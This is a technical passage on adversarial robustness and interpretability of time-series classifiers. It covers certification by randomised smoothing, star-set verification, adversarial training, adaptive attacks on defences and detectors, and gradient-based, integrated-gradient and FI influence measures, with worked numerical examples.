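An attack that succeeds within the threat model proves that a signal can be broken, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the signal is robust, since a better attack might succeed. The smallest perturbation found is therefore never smaller than the true smallest, and scores based on it can only overstate robustness. If a stronger attack broke the fourth signal at 0.05 instead of 0.10, robust accuracy at 0.05 would fall from 67 to 50 percent and the median from 0.08 to 0.055. The naive test at CERN understated robustness only because it counted altered signals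 that violated the threat model.

A guarantee, or certificate, is a proof that no permitted change below a certain size alters a signal's class. It gives a lower bound on the threshold at which the class changes, while a successful attack gives an upper bound. If a method certifies a signal up to 0.01 and an attack changes its class at 0.04, the threshold is between the two, provided both numbers refer to the same model and norm.

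### Certifying a classifier by adding noise

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into one that comes with a guarantee:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every reading, classify the result, and repeat this many times, for example 1,000.
2. Return the class with the most votes.
3. Calculate from the vote count a lower bound p on the true probability of that class under noise.
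4. If p is above one half, no change with an L2 size below R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the answer.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so with σ = 0.4 the certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p) is 0.51. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the L2 guarantee, and *Quadratic Advantage with Quantum Randomized Smoothing Applied to Time-Series Analysis* (2024) states the formula for a one-dimensional classifier.

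The noisy copies form a cloud around the signal, and the worst case is a flat decision boundary. If 90 percent of the cloud lies on the correct side of a flat boundary, the boundary is 1.28σ from the signal. Moving the signal that far towards the boundary puts the centre of the cloud on it, and the vote is tied. Any smaller move leaves the correct class with a majority.

The guarantee covers the voting classifier, not the original network, and it has a small chance of being wrong because p is estimated from a sample. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes slow prediction and certification as the method's main weakness. The number of votes also limits the radius. Even if all 1,000 votes agree, a tester who accepts a 0.1 percent chance of error gets a p of only about 0.993, so R cannot exceed about 2.5σ.

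In *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) tested smoothing on six UCR datasets with three architectures, using a related formula for the radius. The table gives their results for a single InceptionTime network on two of the datasets.

| Dataset | σ | Accuracy | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| CricketX (gestures) | 0.1 | 82.3% | 0.230 |
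| CricketX | 0.4 | 83.1% | 0.814 |
| CricketX | 1.6 | 78.5% | 2.078 |
| ChlorineConcentration | 0.1 | 82.1% | 0.144 |
| ChlorineConcentration | 0.4 | 59.5% | 0.243 |
| ChlorineConcentration | 1.6 | 54.8% | 3.228 |

The largest radius in the table is probably the least useful. At the noise level that produced it, all three architectures had accuracies between 53.7 and 55.1 percent on ChlorineConcentration under all four versions of the method, which suggests that the classifiers gave nearly every signal the same class. A certified radius means little without the accuracy, because a classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust.

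Dong and colleagues also made the votes more consistent by averaging the network's output over five copies of each noisy signal, each with about a tenth of its readings set to zero. On ChlorineConcentration with σ = 0.4, this raised the average radius from 0.243 to as much as 0.540 at similar accuracy. Training took about a fifth as long as for an ensemble of five separate networks. The averaging usually lowered accuracy on a network with a recurrent part, perhaps because recurrent networks are more sensitive to missing readings.

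L2 certificates are also weak against changes spread over a long signal. In CERN's noise model, every reading in two channels can move by up to 0.12 standard deviations, which over 600 time steps can add up to an L2 size of 4.2. With 1,000 votes, certifying that radius would take noise of about 1.7 standard deviations, larger than the signal's own variation. Other distance measures need other forms of smoothing. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023), for instance, adapts Wasserstein smoothing from images to signals.

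### Proving robustness layer by layer

Formal verification works with the whole set of permitted signals at once. The verifier passes the set through the network one layer at a time, then checks whether any point in the resulting set of outputs gives the wrong class.

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a verification tool built on star sets. A star set is a centre plus a weighted sum of directions, with linear limits on the weights. For an L-infinity budget of ε, the centre is the original signal, and each reading has its own direction, with a weight between −ε and ε. Convolutions and averages are linear, so the tool can compute their effect on a star set exactly.

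The difficulty comes from the step that replaces negative values with zero. If a value can be positive or negative within the set, an exact method has to split the set into two cases. Twenty such values can produce over a million cases. CERN's network applies this step to 262,080 values for each window, although only those that can take either sign require a split.

Approximate methods avoid the splitting by using a larger set that is easier to handle. Suppose the margin is 0.05 + a − b, where a and b both equal x when x is positive and zero otherwise, and x lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The margin is always 0.05, because a and b are equal. A method that keeps only their separate ranges, 0 to 0.1, finds a lowest possible margin of −0.05, so it cannot verify the signal and returns "unknown", which is not evidence of a failure. How often this happens depends heavily on the method. In a test with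 rounding errors in a digit classifier's weights, Tumlin and colleagues' method verified 69 of 100 images, while an older method verified 13.

Researchers have also applied star sets to time series. *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (2023) covers variable-length inputs, which NNV3 now supports too. *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) covers two LSTMs and a network that combines convolutional and LSTM layers. For networks too large to analyze exactly, NNV3 can sample inputs and give a probabilistic guarantee, which is weaker than a proof for every permitted signal.

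Many of these tools cannot handle the square root and division used to normalise each window separately, so Fink and colleagues relied on attacks. Freezing the mean and standard deviation at their original values would make the step linear, but the proof would then apply to a different pipeline from the one in use. Engineers who need a proof could instead normalise every window with the same constants, taken from the training data. The network would then have to handle changes in the signal's overall level, which normalising each window separately removes.

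Smoothing avoids this problem because it only needs to run the classifier. The tester can add the noise to the recording and treat normalisation, padding and the network as a single function. The guarantee then covers L2 changes to the recording, with the limits already described.

### Training on altered signals

Adversarial training minimises the average over the training signals of

max L(f(x + δ), y), taken over all perturbations δ within the budget

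where L is the loss, f the network and y the correct class. In practice:

1. Take a batch of training signals.
2. Run an attack, usually PGD, against the network's current weights.
3. Calculate the loss on the altered signals with their original labels, often together with the loss on the unaltered ones.
4. Adjust the weights to lower this loss, and repeat with the next batch.

The attack has to run again after each update, because perturbations made for the old weights may not work on the new ones. This makes the method slow. With 40 attack iterations, Han needed about 22 times the ordinary training time for InceptionTime and 38 times for ResNet18.

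At CERN, Fink and colleagues trained the network further on PGD examples that followed their noise model. The columns after clean accuracy give robust accuracy at three shared budgets. In each case, the own budget is one fifth of the shared budget.

| Network | Clean accuracy | At 0.05 | At 0.10 | At 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.939 | 0.872 | 0.794 | 0.392 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.943 | 0.919 | 0.862 | 0.578 |

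About 20 more of the 296 windows kept their class at the middle budget, which matches the measured noise, and about 55 more did at the largest budget.

In earlier work on time series, Han found that adversarial training on the UCR archive lowered InceptionTime's clean accuracy from 0.823 to 0.807 but raised its robust accuracy under PGD from 0.437 to 0.538.

The results may conflict less than they seem to. The improvement at CERN from 0.939 to 0.943 is a difference of one window. A loss as large as Han's would be about five windows, which could easily be chance in a test set of this size. The safest reading is that fine-tuning did not noticeably harm clean accuracy.

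There are also reasons to expect a smaller loss at CERN. Fine-tuning starts from weights that already classify clean signals well. Fink and colleagues found that it gave higher clean and robust accuracy than full adversarial training, though they give no figures. They also suggest that altered signals act as extra training data when real examples are scarce. But scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because Hartl and colleagues saw almost no change in accuracy after adversarial training on datasets with over two million network flows.

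A third possible explanation is the choice of perturbations. The CERN group and Hartl's group allowed only changes that could plausibly occur, whereas Han allowed any change of up to 0.1 at each reading. If some of Han's changes alter a signal's true class, the network trains on wrong labels. One could test these explanations by training the CERN network both from scratch and by fine-tuning, using realistic and unrestricted noise in each case, and repeating each combination with several random seeds.

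Hartl and colleagues also tried the much simpler defence of removing the features that an attacker can change. Without packet lengths and timing, accuracy over complete flows fell only from 99.7 to about 99.3 percent. Within their threat model, this gives complete protection without any certification, because nothing the attacker can change reaches the classifier. However, it also makes detection slower. Accuracy on individual packets fell from 99.1 to 96.7 percent, probably because lengths and timing are especially useful early in a flow.

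### Attacking the defence as well as the classifier

A defence can make an attack fail without making the classifier more robust. Suppose an engineer rounds every reading to the nearest 0.1 before classification. A tiny change to a reading almost never changes its rounded value, so the gradient is zero, PGD returns the signal unchanged, and robust accuracy appears to equal clean accuracy. But raising a reading from 0.44 to 0.46 changes its rounded value from 0.4 to 0.5, so a change of 0.02 reaches the network as a change of 0.1. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient and then test the altered signals on the complete system.

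Experiments on foundation models, large networks pre-trained on time series from many fields, show a similar pattern. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* covers TimeMoE, a forecasting model that sends each input through only some of its parts. On all eight datasets, an attack that only queried the model increased its error more than PGD did. On weather data, PGD raised the error by 4 percent and the query attack by 41 percent. A tester who used only PGD would have greatly overestimated TimeMoE's robustness, probably because the switching between parts interferes with the gradient.

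This matters for the defences that Han compared with adversarial training. Distillation trains a second network on the softened class probabilities of a first one. For each signal, the shuffled defence randomly chooses whether to add noise, set some readings to zero, smooth the signal or leave it unchanged. The averaged defence trains six networks, one for each of these options, and averages their outputs. The table gives the lowest robust accuracy under any of six attacks, since an attacker can choose the most effective one.

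| Defence | Clean accuracy | Lowest robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.823 | 0.437 (PGD) | 1× |
| Adversarial training | 0.807 | 0.509 (SWAP) | 22× |
| Distillation | 0.808 | 0.457 (PGD) | 3× |
| Shuffled | 0.621 | 0.532 (Carlini-Wagner) | 1.3× |
| Averaged | 0.839 | 0.543 (iterative method) | 6.5× |

The averaged defence has the best clean and robust accuracy. However, Han attributes the success of the random defences partly to their disrupting gradients, which a stronger attack would be designed to overcome. Such an attack averages the gradient over many random draws before each step, which gives a direction that works for most of them. Han's attacks took up to 1,000 small steps and may have done some of this averaging, but a proper test would do it deliberately. Distillation looks good against Carlini-Wagner, at 0.571, but poor against PGD, so testing with Carlini-Wagner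 alone would have been misleading.

Adversarial training needs the same scrutiny. Han trained with PGD, and robust accuracy was 0.538 under PGD but lower under SWAP. After any hardening, the tester should generate new perturbations against the finished system and include attacks not used in training. Perturbed signals from earlier tests are useful only for checking that known failures are fixed.

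### Detecting attacks

A detector tries to flag altered signals instead of classifying them correctly. In *Recurrence-based Disentanglement for Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Timeseries Classifiers*, Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar (2023) turn each signal into an image in which every pixel is the difference between readings at two times. Perturbations appear as small local marks, which standard image filters can strengthen or weaken. A detector trained only on clean signals then looks for unusual images. It outperformed an earlier method on all 85 datasets taken together, but the researchers assumed the attacker did not know about the detector and left stronger tests for later.

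ReLATE+, the 2025 system by Kocal and colleagues, checks signals for unusual frequencies with two detectors, one based on the Fourier transform and the other on the wavelet transform. It takes the larger share of signals flagged by either detector, and labels the dataset clean if that share is below 13 percent, fully attacked if it is above 87 percent and partly attacked in between. It correctly labelled 40 of 42 combinations of six datasets and seven attacks as fully attacked. But it also labelled one of the six clean datasets as attacked, because the Fourier detector flagged every signal in it. Two other clean datasets had flag rates of 12.2 percent, just under the 13 percent threshold, so ReLATE+ could easily mislabel a new dataset.

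Flag rates like these would be a problem for screening individual signals. If one signal in 1,000 is an attack and a detector catches 99 percent of attacks but also flags 10 percent of clean signals, only about 1 percent of its alarms are real.

Smaller perturbations are also harder to detect. When Kocal and colleagues reduced epsilon from 0.1 to 0.01, the average detection rate of the wavelet method fell from about 91 to 44 percent. Both errors on fully attacked datasets involved DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.

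An attacker who knows about the detector can add the detector's score to the attack's objective and look for a change that fools both the classifier and the detector. This is practical for ReLATE+ because gradients are easy to compute through Fourier and wavelet transforms. The smooth attacks described earlier would be a good first test, since they already avoid the fast changes that wavelets detect well. The tester should count an attack as successful only if it changes the class without raising an alarm, and should also report false alarms on clean signals.

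### Comparing architectures

ReLATE+ also chooses among 14 architectures. For a new dataset, it finds the most similar dataset in a library of earlier tests, takes the three architectures that did best there, and trains and tests only those. On clean data, its choices averaged 93.5 percent accuracy, compared with 95.0 for the best architecture on each dataset and 81.0 for a random choice. When every signal was under attack, the attack success rate was 1.9 percentage points higher than with the best possible choice and 16.3 points lower than with a random one.

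The choice of architecture affects robustness, but it doesn't solve the problem. On one set of gestures, attacks still succeeded against the selected network 42.9 percent of the time. On average, the worst architecture was only about 1.5 points worse than a random choice, which suggests that most of the 14 were about equally vulnerable. Selecting by attack success also risks choosing the network whose gradients are hardest to use rather than the most robust one. Kocal and colleagues reduce this risk by including an attack that needs no gradients, and a tester should check that the selected network also does well against that attack alone.

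The results for foundation models cover only forecasting. Google's TimesFM was by far the most fragile under PGD. Its error rose by 15 to 49 times the original error, depending on the dataset, when averaged over budgets that were mostly large. UniTS was among the most robust under both kinds of attack. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* attributes this to pre-training on several tasks, which is plausible but not established, because the comparison includes only a few models and they differ in many ways.

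Larger versions of a model were usually more vulnerable to PGD, but size had no consistent effect under query attacks. Larger models may therefore be more fragile, or just easier to attack through their gradients. Longer inputs also helped the attacker. When half of the readings could be changed, extending the input from 128 to 512 readings increased the error under PGD more than sevenfold. A classifier built on one of these models might behave quite differently, because a forecast can drift gradually while a class changes only when the margin crosses zero. Testing this would require training a classification layer on top of each model and attacking the whole system with both gradients and queries, using the same signals and budgets as for the smaller networks.

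## Computing influence measures

A successful attack shows that a classifier fails on a signal, but it reveals little about which parts of the signal or the network the prediction depends on. Engineers compute influence measures to find this out, and many need only one forward and one backward pass. The word "influence" has three meanings in this literature.

| Measure | What changes | Question it answers |
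|---|---|---|
| Input or filter influence | One reading, or one filter's output | Which parts of this signal or network affect the output most? |
| FI measure | Some readings or some of the network's weights | How far can a small change move an objective such as the loss, relative to how much it changes the predicted probabilities? |
| Training-data influence | The weight given to one training example | Which training signals led the model to this prediction? |

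### The influence of a training example

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate how a prediction would change if one example had been missing from the training data. Retraining the network once for every example would take far too long, so they use a formula:

influence of z = −∇L(test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example, and both gradients are with respect to the network's weights. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Read from right to left, the formula starts with ∇L(z), which describes how the loss on z changes with the weights. Multiplying by H⁻¹ converts this gradient into a shift in the weights, which is small in directions where the average training loss curves steeply. Multiplying by ∇L(test) converts the shift into a change in the loss on the test signal. Dividing the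 influence by the number of training examples and reversing the sign gives the estimated effect of removing z.

For example, if a model predicts the same number for everything and is trained on the values 1, 2 and 6 with a squared-error loss, its best prediction is their mean, 3. The method estimates that removing the 6 would lower the prediction by 1, but it actually falls by 1.5, to the mean of 1 and 2. The estimate improves with more data, and with 100 values it would be only 1 percent too small. For a logistic regression model trained on 55,000 handwritten digits, Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched the results of removing examples and retraining. The theory assumes a loss with a single minimum, which deep networks don't have, but the estimates were still informative for a convolutional network.

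The derivation of these functions changes only the training data and the weights, whereas an adversarial attack changes only the signal. They are easy to confuse with measures of adversarial noise because both involve gradients and small changes. Koh and Liang also derived the effect of slightly altering a training input, and used it to make altered training images that caused errors on unaltered test images. This is a different threat model because the attacker needs access to the training set. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) makes the same distinction for text, between heatmaps over the words of an input and scores for training examples. Training-data influence could help a tester find the mislabelled recording behind an error, but it can't show where noise in a new signal would do the most harm.

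### Input influence and filter influence

Siddiqui and colleagues compute input influence in four steps:

1. Pass the signal through the network.
2. Use backpropagation to find the derivative of the output with respect to each reading.
3. Take the absolute values, since only the strength of the effect matters here.
4. Subtract the smallest value from all of them, and divide by the difference between the largest and the smallest.

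The last step gives an influence map that runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the derivatives at four readings are −0.8, 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1. Their absolute values run from 0.1 to 0.8, so rescaling them gives a map of 1, 0.14, 0.57 and 0. FGSM instead keeps the signs of the gradient and discards the sizes.

Rescaling makes maps easy to plot, but it loses information. Derivatives a thousand times smaller would give the same map, so two maps can't show which of two signals affects the output more strongly. The weakest reading also gets a 0 even if it matters almost as much as the strongest, so influences of 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82 become 0, 0.5 and 1. A tester should therefore keep the raw values along with the map.

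To compute a filter's influence, Siddiqui and colleagues take the derivative of the network's output with respect to each value in the series the filter produces, then add up the absolute values of these derivatives. Derivatives of 0.3, −0.2, 0 and 0.1 give an influence of 0.6. Without the absolute values, positive and negative effects would partly cancel. Time steps where the filter is inactive add nothing, because the network has replaced the filter's negative values there with zero. Since the sum grows with the length of the series, it is safer to compare filters within one layer than across layers.

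They also compute the influence of each reading on each filter, which shows what part of the signal a filter responds to. On their practice dataset of pressure, temperature and torque, the maps highlighted sudden peaks. The network relied mostly on temperature and torque, which makes sense because they had put no anomalies in the pressure channel. Most filters in their networks contributed nothing to a given prediction, and the filters that did contribute varied with the input.

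### Why influence vanishes for confident predictions

In a two-class model, the probability of one class is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is that class's logit minus the other's. The derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), so the chain rule gives

∂p/∂x = p(1 − p) · ∂z/∂x

for any reading x. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5, about 0.01 at p = 0.99 and about 0.0001 at p = 0.9999. Siddiqui and colleagues prove that all influence disappears when p is exactly 0 or 1, and that the same happens with softmax. In theory, no finite logit gives a probability of exactly 1, but computers round. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, p becomes 1 once z exceeds about 17. Every influence is then zero, and the rescaling step has to divide zero by zero.

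Before rounding sets in, rescaling a single two-class map cancels the factor, because it is the same for every reading. The factor does distort comparisons between signals and averages over a dataset. A signal with p = 0.9999 has 1/2,500 of the weight of one with p = 0.5 and the same slopes in z, so an average influence mostly reflects the signals the model is unsure about.

A low influence of this kind is also a poor guide to how far the signal is from the decision boundary. If z is 9.2 and a change of 1 in some reading lowers it by 50, a change of 0.2 in that reading flips the class, even though a tiny change barely affects p. This saturation can also stall gradient attacks, as described earlier.

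The simplest remedy is to differentiate a logit instead of a probability, which removes the factor. The margin is better than a single logit. Raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a reading can have a large influence on one logit and none on the prediction.

Another remedy divides the logits by a temperature T greater than 1 before softmax, which makes the probabilities less extreme without changing the ranking of the classes. When p = 0.9999, a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.99 and makes the derivative about 50 times larger. Siddiqui and colleagues advise keeping T very close to 1, because the temperature also scales the gradients. But a temperature of 1.1 only doubles the derivative in this example, so following their advice doesn't help much.

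*TSXplain* (Munir, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2019) instead adds a penalty during training that discourages large values just before the final sigmoid. This prevents extreme confidence but produces a different network, which is fine for engineers who intend to use the new one. A tester who has to examine a network already in service can differentiate the margin, which takes less computation and leaves the network unchanged.

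### Checking influence by removing filters and readings

Siddiqui and colleagues tested filter influence on a network that forecasts internet traffic. They averaged each filter's influence over the training set, then set the weights of one filter to zero and measured the error without further training. The table gives the increase in mean squared error.

| Layer | Least influential filter removed | Most influential filter removed |
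|---|---|---|
| First | 0.05% | 222% |
| Second | 0% | 381% |
| Third | 0% | 8,002% |

The 8,002 percent figure looks dramatic partly because it refers to squared error. The mean absolute error rose about eightfold, from 0.030 to 0.248. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that removing a filter lowers the expected output, so part of the added error may be a constant shift that brief retraining could correct.

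The test shows that, in this network, the measure can separate a filter that matters a great deal from one that doesn't. It was a fairly easy test, though, because the least influential filters in the second and third layers may never have been active, in which case counting how often each filter was active would also have found them. The experiment removed only the most and the least influential filter from each layer, and no randomly chosen ones, so it can't show whether the ranking in between is right. It covered only forecasting and did not test input influence. Deleting a filter is also a large change inside the network, whereas an attacker makes small changes to the signal.

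Munir and colleagues did a similar check on readings. Their network correctly identified 1,511 anomalous sequences in the test set of the pressure, temperature and torque data. Their system used influence and simple statistics to select points in these sequences, and they replaced those points with a straight line between the neighbouring readings. The prediction changed to "normal" for 73.0 percent of the sequences, and for 87.3 percent when they also replaced one reading on either side.

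This is good evidence that the system often located the anomaly, since smoothing a signal at a random point would rarely remove its one odd spike. But a signal without its anomaly is normal, so the changed prediction was usually correct and doesn't reveal a weakness in the network.

### The FI measure

A raw gradient depends on units and scaling. If you double one filter's weights and bias, then halve the weights that the next layer applies to its output, the network makes the same predictions, but the filter's influence as measured by the raw gradient is half as large. Shu and Zhu (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, wanted a measure without this problem so that they could compare changes to parts of a network with very different scales.

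Their FI measure is the largest value, over all directions in which a small perturbation could go, of

(change in the objective)² / (distance moved by the predictions)²

The objective is usually the cross-entropy loss. The distance comes from the Fisher information, which measures how quickly the model's predicted probabilities change as the perturbation grows. For a single reading, the Fisher information is the squared slope of each class's log-probability with respect to that reading, averaged over the classes and weighted by their predicted probabilities.

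Shu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *mFI-PSO*, give the general formula in compact form:

FI = g · G⁺ · gᵀ

Here g is the gradient of the objective with respect to the perturbation, G is the Fisher information matrix, and G⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which inverts G only in the directions where the predictions change. Without G⁺, the formula would be the squared L2 norm of the gradient. G has no ordinary inverse when there are more readings than classes. With three classes and 600 readings, for example, G is a 600 by 600 matrix, but the probabilities can change in at most two independent directions.

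Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.8, and the logit difference rises by 1 for each volt added to a reading. The log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect classes then have slopes of 0.2 and −0.8. The Fisher information is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, and the squared gradient of the loss is 0.2² = 0.04. The influence measure FI is the squared gradient divided by the Fisher information, 0.04/0.16 = 0.25. If the reading is in millivolts instead, the slopes are a thousand times smaller. The squared gradient and the Fisher information are both a million times smaller, so FI is still 0.25. Shu and Zhu prove that FI stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of scale or coordinates.

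Because of the invariance, FI doesn't measure how strongly a reading affects the output. If the logit difference rises by 50 per volt instead of 1, that factor cancels too, and FI is again 0.25. With two classes and cross-entropy, FI is (1 − p)/p for every reading that affects the output, where p is the probability of the correct class. An FI map of a two-class signal would therefore have the same value wherever it isn't zero, so it could not rank the readings that affect the output.

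With more classes, FI can differ between readings, because some readings mainly move probability from one wrong class to another. But for a complete signal, FI will usually be (1 − p)/p again, because some combined change to the readings can usually change the probability of the correct class without changing the relative probabilities of the others. In that case, FI gives the same ranking as the loss.

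Shu and Zhu's experiments, now of historical interest, used two image networks on CIFAR10 (small photographs) and MNIST (handwritten digits). In one experiment, they added 2,700 images of overlapping digits to the 54,000 ordinary training images and labelled each added image with one of its two digits at random. Using FI to detect these outliers gave better precision and recall than using the size of the gradient. If FI reduces to (1 − p)/p here, ranking the images by loss should have worked about as well, but they did not test this.

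They also recommended DenseNet121 over ResNet50, partly because its FI values were lower. On the CIFAR10 test photographs, the 95th percentile was 0.35 for DenseNet121 and 0.68 for ResNet50, which would correspond to probabilities of 74 and 60 percent for the predicted class. They also mapped FI for single pixels, where it can be more informative than the loss, and the maps highlighted areas in or around the object. They then showed two images in which slightly altering the highest-ranked pixel changed the prediction. The mFI-PSO method later combined FI with a search algorithm to attack images.

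### Alternatives to a raw gradient

A gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of a signal, and Siddiqui and colleagues accept that their influence values are unstable for this reason. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a path instead. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline, usually all zeros, to the signal x:

attribution of reading j = (x_j − baseline_j) × average of ∂F/∂x_j along the path

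Integrated gradients attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the signal and its output for the baseline. If a model takes one reading x and outputs p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the gradient at x = 9.2 is only 0.0001. The integrated gradient from a baseline of 0 is about 0.5, because the path includes the region where p rises from 0.5 to almost 1.

Occlusion replaces a stretch of the signal with a neutral value and measures how much the output changes. It needs one extra forward pass per stretch and no gradients. These methods can disagree, for example on a toy model with output min(x1 + x2, 1) + 0.2·x3, where all three readings are 1 and the baseline is 0.

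| Reading | Gradient | Integrated gradient | Occlusion of this reading alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| x2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| x3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The first two readings supply the same evidence, like two heartbeats that show the same abnormality. Removing either one alone does not change the output, but removing both lowers it by 1, so occlusion needs to cover groups of readings as well as single ones. The gradient of zero is also correct, since a tiny change to x1 does not change the output. Occlusion is useful for finding what produced the output, and the gradient for finding what small noise could do to it.

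Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, point out two problems with applying integrated gradients to signals. A path from zero scales the whole signal up, so it never breaks the relationships between readings, and it passes through signals unlike any in the training data. The second problem is quite severe for z-normalised windows, because every real window in the pipeline has a standard deviation of 1, but halfway along the path the standard deviation is 0.5. The TIMING method keeps random stretches of the signal at their recorded values and scales only the rest, which keeps the path closer to real signals.

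Using zero as the neutral value in occlusion can similarly create a sudden jump at each end of the stretch, and a model trained to find jumps may react to that. Munir and colleagues avoided most of this problem by drawing a straight line between neighbouring readings instead.

One can also leave a feature out during training and measure how much accuracy falls, as Hartl and colleagues did with packet lengths and timing in the experiment described earlier. Retraining avoids unnatural replacement values because the new model learns from signals without the feature. But it measures whether the feature is necessary for the task, not how much the original model used it. A model may depend heavily on packet timing even if a retrained one could classify accurately without it.

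*TimeSliver* (2026) scores influence maps by retraining. It ranks the time points by their influence in a map, trains new models on only the top-ranked points, and averages the accuracy over four architectures. If accuracy stays high, the top-ranked points carry information about the class, although the original network may have been using others.

### How well the maps find the relevant readings

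The most thorough test on multichannel signals is from Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. They built 70 synthetic datasets of signals with 50 channels and 50 time steps. In most datasets, they added 1 to certain points in one class and subtracted 1 from the same points in the other, so a good map should highlight those points. They tested ten methods, including raw gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion, on two recurrent networks, a temporal convolutional network and a transformer. They reported results only for networks with accuracy above 95 percent.

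The methods mostly found the right time steps but not the right channels within them. If one channel mattered at a time step, the map tended to highlight nearly every channel at that step. The choice of architecture affected the results more than the method did, and in many cases the maps were hardly better than random.

To improve the maps, Ismail and colleagues masked each time step and measured how much the whole map changed, then did the same for each channel at the time steps that mattered. They multiplied the two scores to get a new map. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect map, for the convolutional network on two datasets.

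| Method | Informative block in a fixed place | Informative block that moves |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.331 | 0.225 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.294 | 0.241 |
| Deep SHAP (contributions relative to a set of reference signals) | 0.344 | 0.288 |
| Gradient with the two-step correction | 0.399 | 0.335 |

The correction helps, but it requires computing many extra maps, and the scores are still low. Rearranging the data into a single channel gave much better results. Many UCR datasets have only one channel, so maps for those classifiers may be more reliable than these scores suggest.

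A network can also classify well without using every informative point, so a map may score badly for correctly leaving out points the network didn't use. Ismail and colleagues tried to allow for this by masking the highlighted points and measuring the drop in accuracy. But the methods that caused the largest drops often had the lowest precision and recall, so the two kinds of test often ranked the methods differently.

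Later work has not settled which method is best. Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022) compared nine methods on six quality measures in *Don't Get Me Wrong*, and none was consistently ahead. Jang and colleagues found that part of the problem is how researchers score the maps. Suppose one reading raises the probability by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3. Removing both at once leaves the probability unchanged, so a method that correctly picked these two readings would get no credit. Jang and colleagues instead remove the readings one at a time and add up the absolute changes.

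On hospital records used to predict death, the cumulative score reversed the ranking obtained by counting changed predictions. Masking the top 10 percent of points left 97.4 percent of predictions unchanged with integrated gradients and 93.0 percent with Extrmask, a newer method, which made Extrmask look better. On the cumulative score, where higher is better, integrated gradients reached 0.342 and Extrmask 0.204. TIMING scored 0.366, a small advantage over integrated gradients given the reported uncertainty of 0.021 for each. The cumulative score isn't neutral either, since it counts every jump in the output, including any that occur because a partly erased signal is unlike the training data.

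Tests that remove readings can mislead in other ways. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) compared these tests with the known answer on simple one-channel signals. The tests often rated the maps as better for one class when they were better for the other. For recorded signals, nobody knows the right answer, and removal is usually the only test available.

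Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, test explanation methods without assuming that the network uses every informative point. They build signals from separate components, remove one component cleanly, and treat the change in the network's output as that component's true importance. Across images, tables and time series, nine common methods showed significant limitations. The benchmark concentrates on methods that don't need gradients, so it is only indirect evidence about input influence. Its definition of true importance also has the same limitation as occlusion. In the toy model above, removing x1 or x2 alone changes nothing, so both would have a true importance of zero.

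A tester can run a smaller version of these experiments before trusting a map. The *xaitimesynth* software (Baer, 2026) adds a short, class-specific feature to a background signal and records where it is. The tester can train the same architecture on such signals, compute the maps, and compare their scores with those of randomly shuffled maps. It is best to use a background similar to the real recordings and the same number of channels, since Ismail and colleagues' results changed so much with that number.

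## Are the influential parts of a signal the vulnerable ones?

Whether an influence map can predict where an attack would do the most damage depends on what the attacker is allowed to change.

### Many weak points against a few strong ones

As in the earlier linear examples, an attack with an L-infinity budget of epsilon lowers the margin by about epsilon times the sum of the readings' influences on it.

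Suppose a classifier has two channels. In the raw channel, 5 readings have an influence of 0.4 each and the rest have none. In the second channel, 50 readings have an influence of 0.08 each. The margin is 0.3 and epsilon is 0.1. Changing only the raw channel lowers the margin by 5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.2, so the class stays the same. Changing only the second channel lowers it by 50 × 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.4, so the class changes. The rescaled influence map gives the five raw readings a 1 and those in the second channel only 0.2, so a tester who relied on it would focus on the wrong channel.

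Other limits on the attacker favour the raw channel. The table shows how far the margin falls under the strongest attack each limit allows. Any fall of more than 0.3 changes the predicted class.

| Limit | Raw channel only | Second channel only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 at every reading | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 at any 5 readings | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 at any 5 readings | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| L2 size of 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
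| Absolute changes that add up to 1 (L1) | 0.40 | 0.08 |

Under an L2 budget, the best attack changes each reading in proportion to its influence, so the influential readings get most of the change. Under an L1 budget, the best attack changes only the most influential reading.

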